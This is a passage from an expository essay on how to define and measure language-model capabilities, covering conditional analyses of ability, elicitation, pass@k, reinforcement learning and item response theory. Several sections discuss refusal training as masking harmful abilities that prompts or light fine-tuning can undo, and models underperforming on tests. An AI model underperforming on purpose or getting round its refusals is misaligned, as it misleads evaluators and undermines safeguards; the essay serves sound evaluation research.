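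David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer dropped the "if" in the 1970s and treated "can" as a kind of possibility. On their view, someone can do whatever is compatible with certain facts, and the conversation determines which facts count. If a thief has taken Jane's bicycle, she can still ride given her training and her legs, but not given where the bicycle is. The view that a model has an ability if it succeeds under some conditions is similar, because whether the model has the ability depends on which conditions count.

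Kenny thought that no such account could work. He could pick a red or black card from a pack, but he couldn't pick a red one on request, or a black one. In any situation where he picks a red or black card, he picks a red card or he picks a black card. So if having an ability meant succeeding in one possible situation, he would have one of the two abilities he lacks. Requiring success across many situations avoids this problem, because Kenny gets a red or black card every time but a red one only about half the time. That requirement doesn't rule out coincidences, though, since the model with the 57 prompt and the right 38 sums also succeeds every time.

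*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) revives the conditional analysis. On its account, "John can swim across the river" means that there is some action practically available to John such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. The action he tries need not be the one he ends up performing. Someone who doesn't know which of two switches works the lamp can still turn it on, because pressing the left one is practically available and would turn on the lamp. Lehrer's man can't take a red sweet, because his aversion makes taking one practically unavailable to him.

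But "practically available" means nearly the same as "something he can do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the theory incomplete because it doesn't explain why the sweet is available to most people and not to this man. Kearl and Wallace (2024) argue in *Agentive modals and agentive modality* that the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and that the record of failures suggests no conditional account will succeed. This is a serious objection to a theory of what ability ultimately is, but it matters less to someone who tests language models, who needs a definition that gives the right verdicts, even if it uses related notions. Harding and Sharadin make the same point, and claim only to borrow ingredients from the debate.

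### The conditional analysis for models

Their definition assumes that the tester has already fixed a construct, which supplies the queries for a task φ and a success condition for each. It then runs as follows:

A model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the queries for that task whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

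For short, Harding and Sharadin say that the model "tries" to φ when the first half of the conditional is true. Their behavioural test for trying requires the output to change when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and to stay the same when the change doesn't matter.

A model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" When the tester changes 23 to 24, it answers 58, and when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", it answers 57 again. The model passes both parts, so it was trying to add. With the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it fails the first part. If the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may say 57, but it will probably give a different answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign, and so fail the second part.

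The relevant changes must alter the right answer. Harding and Sharadin describe them as changes to the query, but 24 + 33 is a different query from 23 + 34 and has the same total. A model that adds perfectly would answer 57 to both and fail the first part of the test.

A model can try to do a task without succeeding reliably. The model that never carries answers 52 to 27 + 35 and 53 to 28 + 35, and rewording the questions doesn't change its answers. By the behavioural test, it tries to add. But it gets only 55% of two-digit sums right, which is too unreliable to count as being able to add two-digit numbers.

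The definition itself is less clear about this model. "Adding each column and ignoring the carry" arguably explains its outputs better than "adding" does, because it also predicts the mistakes. On that reading, the model always succeeds at an odd task and never tries to add, so its mistakes don't count against its ability to add. The same reasoning could excuse almost any systematic error. Harding and Sharadin clearly want to allow for failed attempts, so they would presumably reply that the outputs are directed at the sum but the method is faulty. But the outputs alone can't show whether a model is using a faulty method to add or correctly doing a different task.

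The "if" in the definition must also mean more than it does in elementary logic, where an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. UNIFORM never tries to add, so on that reading the conditional would hold for every query and UNIFORM would count as able to add. The definition must mean either that the model would succeed if it did try, or that it succeeds on a reasonable number of real attempts.

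### The protocol, applied to addition

The procedure that Harding and Sharadin propose for testers relies on real attempts. It has five steps:

1. Fix a construct for the capability and generate many queries from it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Turn every query into an input, run the model and record the output.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
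5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

Suppose a tester draws 200 two-digit sums at random and gives them to a base model with three different prompts. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Prompt | Right answers out of 200 | Attempts left after step 4 | Right answers among attempts |
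|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 119 | 124 | 118 (95%) |
| Three worked sums, then the question | 196 | 198 | 196 (99%) |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | 1 | 0 | none |

Given only the question, the base model often continues with another exercise, as a school worksheet would. Step 4 removes these outputs, along with one that happened to contain the right number. The third prompt leaves no outputs to judge. With the second prompt, the model scores 99% on almost the full set of queries, so it can add two-digit numbers.

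A raw score mixes two quantities that the protocol separates:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) + P(no try) × P(success | no try)

For the question alone, this is 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.013, or about 0.595, which matches 119 out of 200. The worked sums raise the share of attempts from 62% to 99% but raise success among attempts by only four percentage points. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples often help by getting the model to do the intended task rather than another. They argue that asking a model to reason step by step instead makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

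Step 4 requires the most computation. With two relevant and two irrelevant changes for every query, the tester needs five runs where an ordinary benchmark needs one, or 3,000 runs for this small example. Throwing outputs away can also distort the result. If the model attempted only the sums that need no carrying, it could score 100% on the remaining queries without being able to carry. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. To follow that advice, a tester should report how many outputs remained and which queries they came from.

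The behavioural test also suits some tasks better than others. In translation, nearly any change to the sentence may change the right output, so testers may have no irrelevant changes to make. It is hard to say how much a memorised question must be reworded to count as new. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, no test of outputs can distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers may then have to examine the model's internal computations.

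### Masked abilities and refusal

Some obstacles to success lie outside the model. Suppose a developer puts a filter between the model and its users, and the filter blocks every harmful output, including instructions for a weapon. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture define, so the filter is part of the background conditions. The model therefore keeps its general ability to produce such instructions, although the model and filter together lack it.

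Philosophers describe such an ability as masked. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Whether a model's ability is masked or missing matters in practice, because someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. Randolph Clarke (2009) objects that, in one ordinary sense, a person is unable to act if something outside their control would prevent them. He is right about that sense, and it is the one that matters to someone using the filtered product. Both claims can be true, as long as it is clear whether each is about the weights or the product.

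The reverse can also happen. Kevin might work for years in a saleroom where he sees only vases he has memorised. He could detect forgeries there without having a general ability to detect them. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answer to every question its users ever ask would serve them well, but it would fail on new questions.

Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the weights. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the ones they prefer more likely. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think this leaves most harmful abilities in place. The training changes the model little compared with pretraining, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, and clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can undo it. In terms of the formula, refusal training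 lowers P(try) and leaves P(success | try) roughly unchanged.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) gives a small example from a case study of a model under the pseudonym Model-Z. The model analysed whether a hiring start-up could compete in Korea, taking into account regulation, market structure and established firms' control of data. At other points it refused to engage. The comparison suggested that neither task difficulty nor a lack of information was the main reason for the refusals. The analysis predicts this pattern, though a case study of one model can't show how common it is.

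Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to try. Many people would say that the training had removed the ability. But the conditional may still be true, since the model might well succeed if it tried. Lehrer's example of the man and the red sweets raises the same problem, which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. They aren't sure that the conditional is definitely true or false in such a case, because their notion of trying is so thin. The protocol can't settle the question either, because step 4 would discard every output under every set of conditions.

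Their fallback is the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, which says the model must have some practically available action that would lead to success if the model tried it. They measure how available an action is by the total probability of all the outputs that count as performing it. After perfect refusal training this probability is close to zero, so the model lacks the ability, which is what most people would say.

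This repair needs two additions. First, someone has to decide how small a probability makes an action unavailable, because software normally turns a model's scores into probabilities that are all above zero. If the chance of an attempt is one in a million, an ordinary user will never see one, but an attacker who runs the model ten million times will see about ten. Second, the same action must work across the queries, or the repair will again count coincidences as ability. Writing "57" is an available action for almost any model, and a model that tries to write it will produce the correct answer to 23 + 34, but that action works for only 38 of the 8,100 sums.

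This repair still treats two quite different models alike. Training might have blocked only the first step of the harmful task in one model, leaving everything needed for the task in place, but destroyed the knowledge in the other. Neither model tries the task, so their outputs look the same. A short round of fine-tuning might tell them apart. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if very little training brings out a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

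### Whether a model can try

Published criticism of Harding and Sharadin's analysis is hard to find. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, for example, adopts the short version without objection. Critics would most likely object to the word "try". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes abilities only to agents, and attributes only dispositions, such as fragility, to mere objects. If a language model is more like an object than an agent, it can't try to do anything, and a definition that depends on trying would seem not to apply to it.

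Harding and Sharadin reply that the choice of word doesn't matter. People say without confusion that a lift is able to carry a certain weight, and the definition uses only facts about how outputs vary with inputs, which exist whether or not the model is an agent. This answers the objection to the definition, but the word may still mislead readers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises researchers who describe models in terms of human beliefs and desires, and doubts that "pretending" fits a system without a single identity. The same doubt could arise about "trying" if readers took it to imply will or effort.

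*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol and does not infer intentions. This definition is simple, and anyone can check a result by repeating the protocol. But if the protocol is an ordinary benchmark, a model that has memorised the questions counts as having the capability, and a model that refuses to answer them counts as lacking it. A careful tester would add new questions, reworded questions and prompts that get past the refusals, and the protocol would then contain most of what Harding and Sharadin mean by a test for trying.

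A more serious objection is that their notion of trying is too weak to give the right verdicts. Suppose a developer has trained a model to add one to every total. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the tester words the question. It passes both parts of the behavioural test, so it counts as trying to add, but it gets every sum wrong, so under the protocol it counts as unable to add. Yet it plainly can add, since anyone could get the right total by subtracting one from its answer.

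The model that never carries also passes the test and makes systematic mistakes, but in its case the verdict that it can't add seems correct. Nobody could repair its answers in the same way, because its answer doesn't determine the right one. It gives 52 for both 21 + 31, which is 52, and 27 + 35, which is 62. The two models therefore differ in what they compute. Their outputs happen to reveal the difference in this example, but for a task more complicated than addition, a tester might have to look inside the model.

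## Which conditions a model may be given

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under at least one set of background conditions, and their test for whether a model is trying still allows a wide range of conditions. A model might answer immediately or after pages of reasoning, with or without a calculator, once or a thousand times. Many disagreements about what a model can do are disagreements about which of these conditions to allow.

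### Prompts, settings and budgets

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* separates a system's identity from its operational context. The identity covers the architecture and weights, the name and version, and whether the model is a fine-tuned variant. The operational context covers how testers access the model, which settings and tools they use, and how many tokens or queries they allow.

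Even a setting that most users never see can decide the result. Software turns the model's score zᵢ for each token into a probability pᵢ using a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives the right answer a 40% probability and a single wrong answer the other 60%. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the wrong answer. The same weights therefore score 40%, 31% or 0% on this question, depending on the temperature.

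A prompt can contain knowledge that the model lacks, as well as worked examples. Suppose a tester pastes in a grammar and dictionary of a rare language, and a model that wasn't trained on the language then translates it well. The model isn't copying finished translations, so its success is no coincidence. But it can translate the language only with the books in the prompt, and a claim that leaves them out would mislead anyone who uses the model without them.

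A model can do more computation if it is allowed to reason before it answers. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do little on an eight-digit sum if it must answer at once. If it may write out the columns first, it can read back each carried digit when it reaches the next column. Testers normally cap the number of tokens, and they count a response as a failure if it reaches the cap before the answer, even if the reasoning is sound.

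Models are difficult to compare because conditions that suit one may not suit another. The benchmark study HELM gave every model the same prompts, on the grounds that prompts are part of what users do. Harding and Sharadin would instead look for the conditions under which each model does best, because a shared prompt may hold one model back for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. That seems right for comparing abilities, but it favours whoever searches longest and spends most. *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) argues that unless evaluations of agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions with tools) control for cost, researchers have a reason to build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard.

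Elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a model's capability. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, distinguishes two common methods. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and add software that helps it work. Or they can fine-tune a model for a particular dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because testers can use one helpful-only model to test many capabilities.

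### The weights or the system around them

The model with the invented scores got only 12% of eight-digit sums right. If it gets 99% right with a calculator, then the model and calculator together can add eight-digit numbers, but the weights alone can't. The weights still contribute capabilities other than addition, such as recognizing that the question calls for a sum and copying both numbers correctly.

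Harding and Sharadin count even the software that splits text into tokens and picks the next token as part of the background conditions, not the model. They regard this as largely a convention, and their "fixed point" perspective is a rule for choosing one: if a feature stays the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, they think it appropriate to treat the whole system as a new model.

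A coding agent shows how the rule works. It consists of a language model, a standing prompt from the developer, a terminal, a file for notes and a program that connects them. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the cycle reaches a limit.

A company choosing between such products will test each one as sold. Only the tasks change, so by the rule the company is testing the whole agent, and "it can fix bugs in large programs" is a claim about the agent. A researcher might put the same weights into five different agents to see which works best. Only the weights then stay fixed, so the terminal and the connecting program are conditions. The company and the researcher may use the same product name and report different capabilities without contradicting each other.

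One weakness of the rule is that it depends on what testers happen to vary. If everyone used the same standing prompt out of habit, the prompt would count as part of the model, even though anybody could change it. The rule also fits attackers badly, since someone who steals the weights can discard the prompt, add tools and fine-tune the model. For questions of safety, it is probably more useful to ask who controls each condition. People using a model through a website usually control the prompt and little else, while those who have downloaded the weights control everything. The same weights may therefore justify different claims depending on how the developer releases them.

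### A success rate of 2%

The number of attempts is an easy condition to overlook. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 35 attempts.

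Whether this counts as an ability depends on whether anyone can pick out the right attempt. A computer can check 100 programs against a set of tests, so a model combined with the checker will usually solve a programming problem of this kind. With medical advice, about 98 of the 100 answers would be wrong and the patient couldn't tell which ones. Failed attempts may also do harm, for instance if an agent deletes files before it finds the right command.

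The formula applies to a single problem, and it can give badly wrong results if used on an average over many. The table shows three invented models on the same 100 problems. Each figure is the model's pass@k, the share of problems it is expected to solve at least once in k attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem on 2% of attempts | 2% | 18% | 87% |
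| Always solves 2 problems and never solves the others | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Solves 40 problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the others | 36% | 40% | 40% |

On an ordinary benchmark the first two models would score the same, but extra attempts help only the first. With one attempt, the third model does far better than the first, but with 100 attempts it does far worse.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes numerical thresholds for single problems. A model counts as capable of solving a problem if its success rate is at least 12.5%, the rate at which eight attempts produce one success on average. It counts as incapable if the rate is below about 2.3%, and rates in between are transitional.

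By this definition, a model with a 2% success rate on a problem is incapable of solving it, even though it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The lower threshold is the highest success rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row, so it gives no reason to treat lower rates as inability. The upper threshold is also lenient, since a model that just meets it will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time. Both thresholds reflect a budget, and someone with a different budget would have reason to choose different ones.

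### Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. The method raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new capabilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

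Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

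A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, there were 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is nearly impossible there because a program must pass all of its tests.

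Yue and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce, and that the model loses some other solutions as a result. As further evidence, they report that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. The first and third models in the table show an exaggerated version of this pattern.

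*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for the opposite view using problems that take several steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. The problem has moved from below the lower threshold to above the upper one, even though training only improved steps the model could already do.

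The experiment behind this argument used four artificial symbol systems, including one based on the rotors of an Enigma machine and one on a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, 22.6% of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts passed the upper threshold, with an average success rate of about 60%. Models are unlikely to have memorised answers in systems like these, so this is good evidence that training on single steps can make longer problems solvable in practice. However, the Llama and Gemma models became less reliable at some single operations they had previously done well.

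These findings conflict less than the conclusions suggest. A model that solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts would solve it at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Yue and colleagues treat 1,024 attempts as a realistic number, so by their standard the original model could probably solve it already. Reinforcement learning adds capabilities if a capability means success within eight attempts, but it may add few if a capability means success within 1,000. The findings still partly disagree, because the trained models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128, while those that Yue and colleagues tested fell behind.

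A more recent study, by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, helps explain why the hardest problems often stay unsolved. In the usual algorithm, the model learns from how each answer's reward rᵢ compares with the average r̄ for its group of answers to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With groups of eight, this happens 85% of the time for a problem the model solves on 2% of attempts, and every time for a problem it never solves.

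Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved within 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. The share solved within 256 attempts rose to 9.8 percentage points above that of the original models. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that a distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

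So the evidence favours the view that ordinary reinforcement learning, at this scale, mostly makes existing capabilities more reliable. But the models in these three studies have at most 32 billion weights, and the training in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* lasted only 100 steps. Leading developers train larger models for much longer, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually give a model capabilities that its base model lacks.

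### When a little training brings out a skill

The twenty solutions per round, though few, may have taught the models new methods, or they may have brought out methods that 256 attempts had failed to reveal. The same uncertainty arises whenever fine-tuning improves a score. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed could measure how hard it is to elicit a capability from the original model.

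Donoway and colleagues measured something close to this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in a model. They chose a small number of weights at random, trained only those, and calculated how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning this recovered. If S₀ is the score before training, Sₙ the score after training n weights and S_full the score after full fine-tuning, the recovered share is

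(Sₙ − S₀) / (S_full − S₀).

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20% to 80%, for example, 50% recovery would mean a score of 50% after changing at most 100 weights. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. The share recovered rose with the number of weights trained along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at the top. This pattern held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families.

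This result is hard to explain unless the models already had most of what they needed. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text. That is enough to hint at which task to do and how to present the answer, but hardly enough for a broad skill.

The number of weights is still a rough measure, because it doesn't show how much the model learned from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting this in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss ℓᵢ on the right answer. From each of these losses they subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, L_final, and they add up the differences:

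EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Two models might both start with a loss of 6 bits per answer and finish with 0.5. One model's loss drops to 1 bit after the first example and to 0.5 after the second, which gives an excess description length of 5.5 + 0.5 = 6 bits. The other's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, which gives about 2,750 bits. The two models would have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the capability already and the second had to learn it. Memorisation doesn't inflate the measure. If the right answers are random, the total stays near zero, because learning them doesn't help with new examples.

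*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable standard, and sometimes took only one example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. This matters for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, but would need much more to teach the model a missing one.

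But a small amount of information can also teach something new if it is simple. The model that never carries lacks only one short rule. A few examples might teach it to carry, but it would be strange to conclude that it could add all along. Quick learning is therefore better evidence of a latent capability when the skill is large, like virology, than when only one step is missing. The logistic curve has no sharp break between eliciting and teaching, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Cai and colleagues interpret their gains as going beyond the base model, but with no more than 60 teacher solutions per model, elicitation could plausibly explain part of them.

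### What a full claim includes

Harding and Sharadin require success under only one set of conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* instead defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, so one odd failure, perhaps from ambiguous wording, doesn't count against the model. Each definition suits a different concern. Someone worried about misuse should care about the best conditions, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A hospital should care about the conditions its staff will provide, including hurried and badly worded questions.

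A full capability claim therefore specifies the model, the task type, the conditions and the reliability. In symbols, a model M has the capability for a task type T under conditions B, at reliability r, if

P(success | M, T, B) ≥ r.

M may be a set of weights or a whole agent, as long as the claim specifies which. B includes the number of attempts and any way of choosing among them. So it can be true both that a set of weights solves a programming problem on 2% of single attempts and that it solves the same problem 87% of the time with 100 attempts and an automatic checker.

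A claim that a model can't do something is harder to support. It has to hold for every set of conditions in some stated range, and testers can try only a few of them. A model may also underperform on a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to test results to allow for dangerous capabilities that the developer, or someone who has stolen the weights, could unlock through later improvements. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR measured how much modest extra elicitation raised the performance of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Any such estimate depends on the methods available at the time, so a claim of inability should state how much prompting, computing power and fine-tuning the testers used.

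## How much of a capability a model has

A capability claim with a fixed reliability r is either true or false, which can lead people to dispute whether models can do something when the real question is how much of it they can do. One such dispute is whether language models can reason. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights solved 61.8% of the easier problems and 13.3% of the harder ones. Someone could cite the first figure to show that the model reasons and the second to show that it doesn't. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the model reasons up to a certain level. To find that level, they needed a scale that measures both how hard a task is and how able a model is.

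### Item response theory

Psychologists who design exams have long used a scale of this kind. Item response theory gives each test item a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and predicts success from the gap between them. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of success is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The slope a, which psychologists call discrimination, determines how sharply the probability of success falls as items get harder.

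If a language model has ability θ = 4.3 and the slope a is 1, its probability of success is σ(1.3), or 79%, at difficulty 3. At difficulty 4.3 it is 50%, and at difficulty 5 it is σ(−0.7), or 33%. If a were 3, these probabilities would be 98%, 50% and 11%. The ability therefore determines where the curve crosses 50%, and the slope determines how steeply it falls.

Some versions add a parameter c for guessing, so the probability becomes c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four answer options and blind guessing, c is 0.25, and the model above would get 50% of items at difficulty 5 right instead of 33%, with no change in its ability.

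Usually nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so software finds the values that best fit a table of which models solved which items. An item that few models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such items gets a high ability. The results therefore depend on which models are in the table.

Some shifts in ability scores are only a matter of convention. The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Analysts often fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and analysts add a much stronger model with an ability of 4. The average is now 1, so resetting it to zero changes the four abilities to −2, −1, 0 and 3. The older models' scores each fall by 1, although their weights and answers are the same.

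A more serious shift occurs when different tasks are difficult for new models than for old ones. Older models might do worse on eight-digit sums than on obscure dates, while newer ones that reason step by step do better on the sums. As researchers add newer models to the table, the estimated difficulty of the sums falls. The estimated ability of an older model tested only on sums then falls too, because its correct answers are now treated as answers to easier questions.

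Factor analysis, which extracts a few underlying factors from the scores of many models, has a similar weakness. If every model in the sample has a capability, or every model lacks it, that capability explains none of the differences between them and the method can't find it. In an essay on their method, Zhou and colleagues, writing as the ADeLe Team, point to conflicting results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, Ilić found one that same year, and the research group Epoch AI found two in 2025. The team attributes the disagreement mostly to differences in the models tested and to narrow sets of benchmarks. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to put many models on one scale, also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. This dependence matters more for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed level than for ranking today's models.

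### ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the difficulty of an item without looking at how any model did on it. Their method is called ADeLe, for "AI evaluation with demand levels". They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026 with additional checks. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write 18 rubrics, one for each scale. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in public sources, and volume, which is how long a competent person would need to complete it.
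2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads one rubric and one test item, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. This is the item's demand level on that scale. Zero means that the item doesn't need the ability at all, and the top level, written 5+, has no upper limit.
3. The model under test attempts all the items.
4. For each scale, software calculates the model's success rate at every demand level and fits a logistic curve, called a characteristic curve.
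5. The model's ability level on that scale is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result is 18 ability levels for each model. Each item also has a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess would fail (75% for a question with four options). Unguessability depends on the item's format, so models get no ability level for it.

To make the scales comparable, the researchers tied the levels to the share of people who would get an item right. As a rule of thumb, about three people in 1,000 would get a level 3 item right, and about three in 10,000 would get a level 4 item right. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

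Step 4 requires care because most items make several demands at once. If a model fails a chemistry problem that also needs difficult logic, the failure may have nothing to do with chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an item for a given scale only if none of its other demands is higher. A problem at level 4 for natural science counts towards the natural science curve if it is at level 3 for logic, but not if it is at level 5. This rule is a compromise, since items that make only one demand are too rare to rely on, and testing every combination of six levels on 19 dimensions would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion.

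They applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. They also tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had higher levels on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, gained most in logic, working with quantities and picking out relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, although only about 300 items tested this.

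### A lower score with the same ability

The results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one of those 15 models, show the difference between performance and ability. For natural science, 3,785 items met the condition in step 4: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model answered 62% of them correctly (its performance), and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3 (its ability).

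Zhou and colleagues then consider what would happen if each of the 699 hardest items appeared 500 times. More than 99% of the test would be at level 5, and the model's score would fall below 40%. But its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3, because only the shares of easier and harder items would have changed. A tester who makes a benchmark harder every year could therefore report falling scores for a model that hasn't changed.

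The ability level stays exactly the same in this example because the extra items are copies. New items at the same level might be harder for the model in ways the rubric doesn't capture. This is most likely at the top, since 5+ includes everything from a graduate exam question to an unsolved problem. If a tester added many items to that level that were much harder, the model's success rate there would fall, and its estimated ability would probably fall too. So the ability level is independent of the mix of items only to the extent that the items at each level are about equally hard.

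### Agreement with people and predictions

The ability levels are meaningful to people only if the ratings follow the rubrics as people understand them. To check this, five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three independent ratings per item. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and values above 0.7 usually count as good. They then discussed and settled their larger differences. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Because these raters had worked on the project, outsiders might agree less about what the rubrics mean.

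A stricter test is whether demand levels can predict which items a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing or for predicting the model's average score on every item. The table compares their predictor with three others, using averages over the models that give stronger models more weight.

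| What the predictor uses | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text of the question, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

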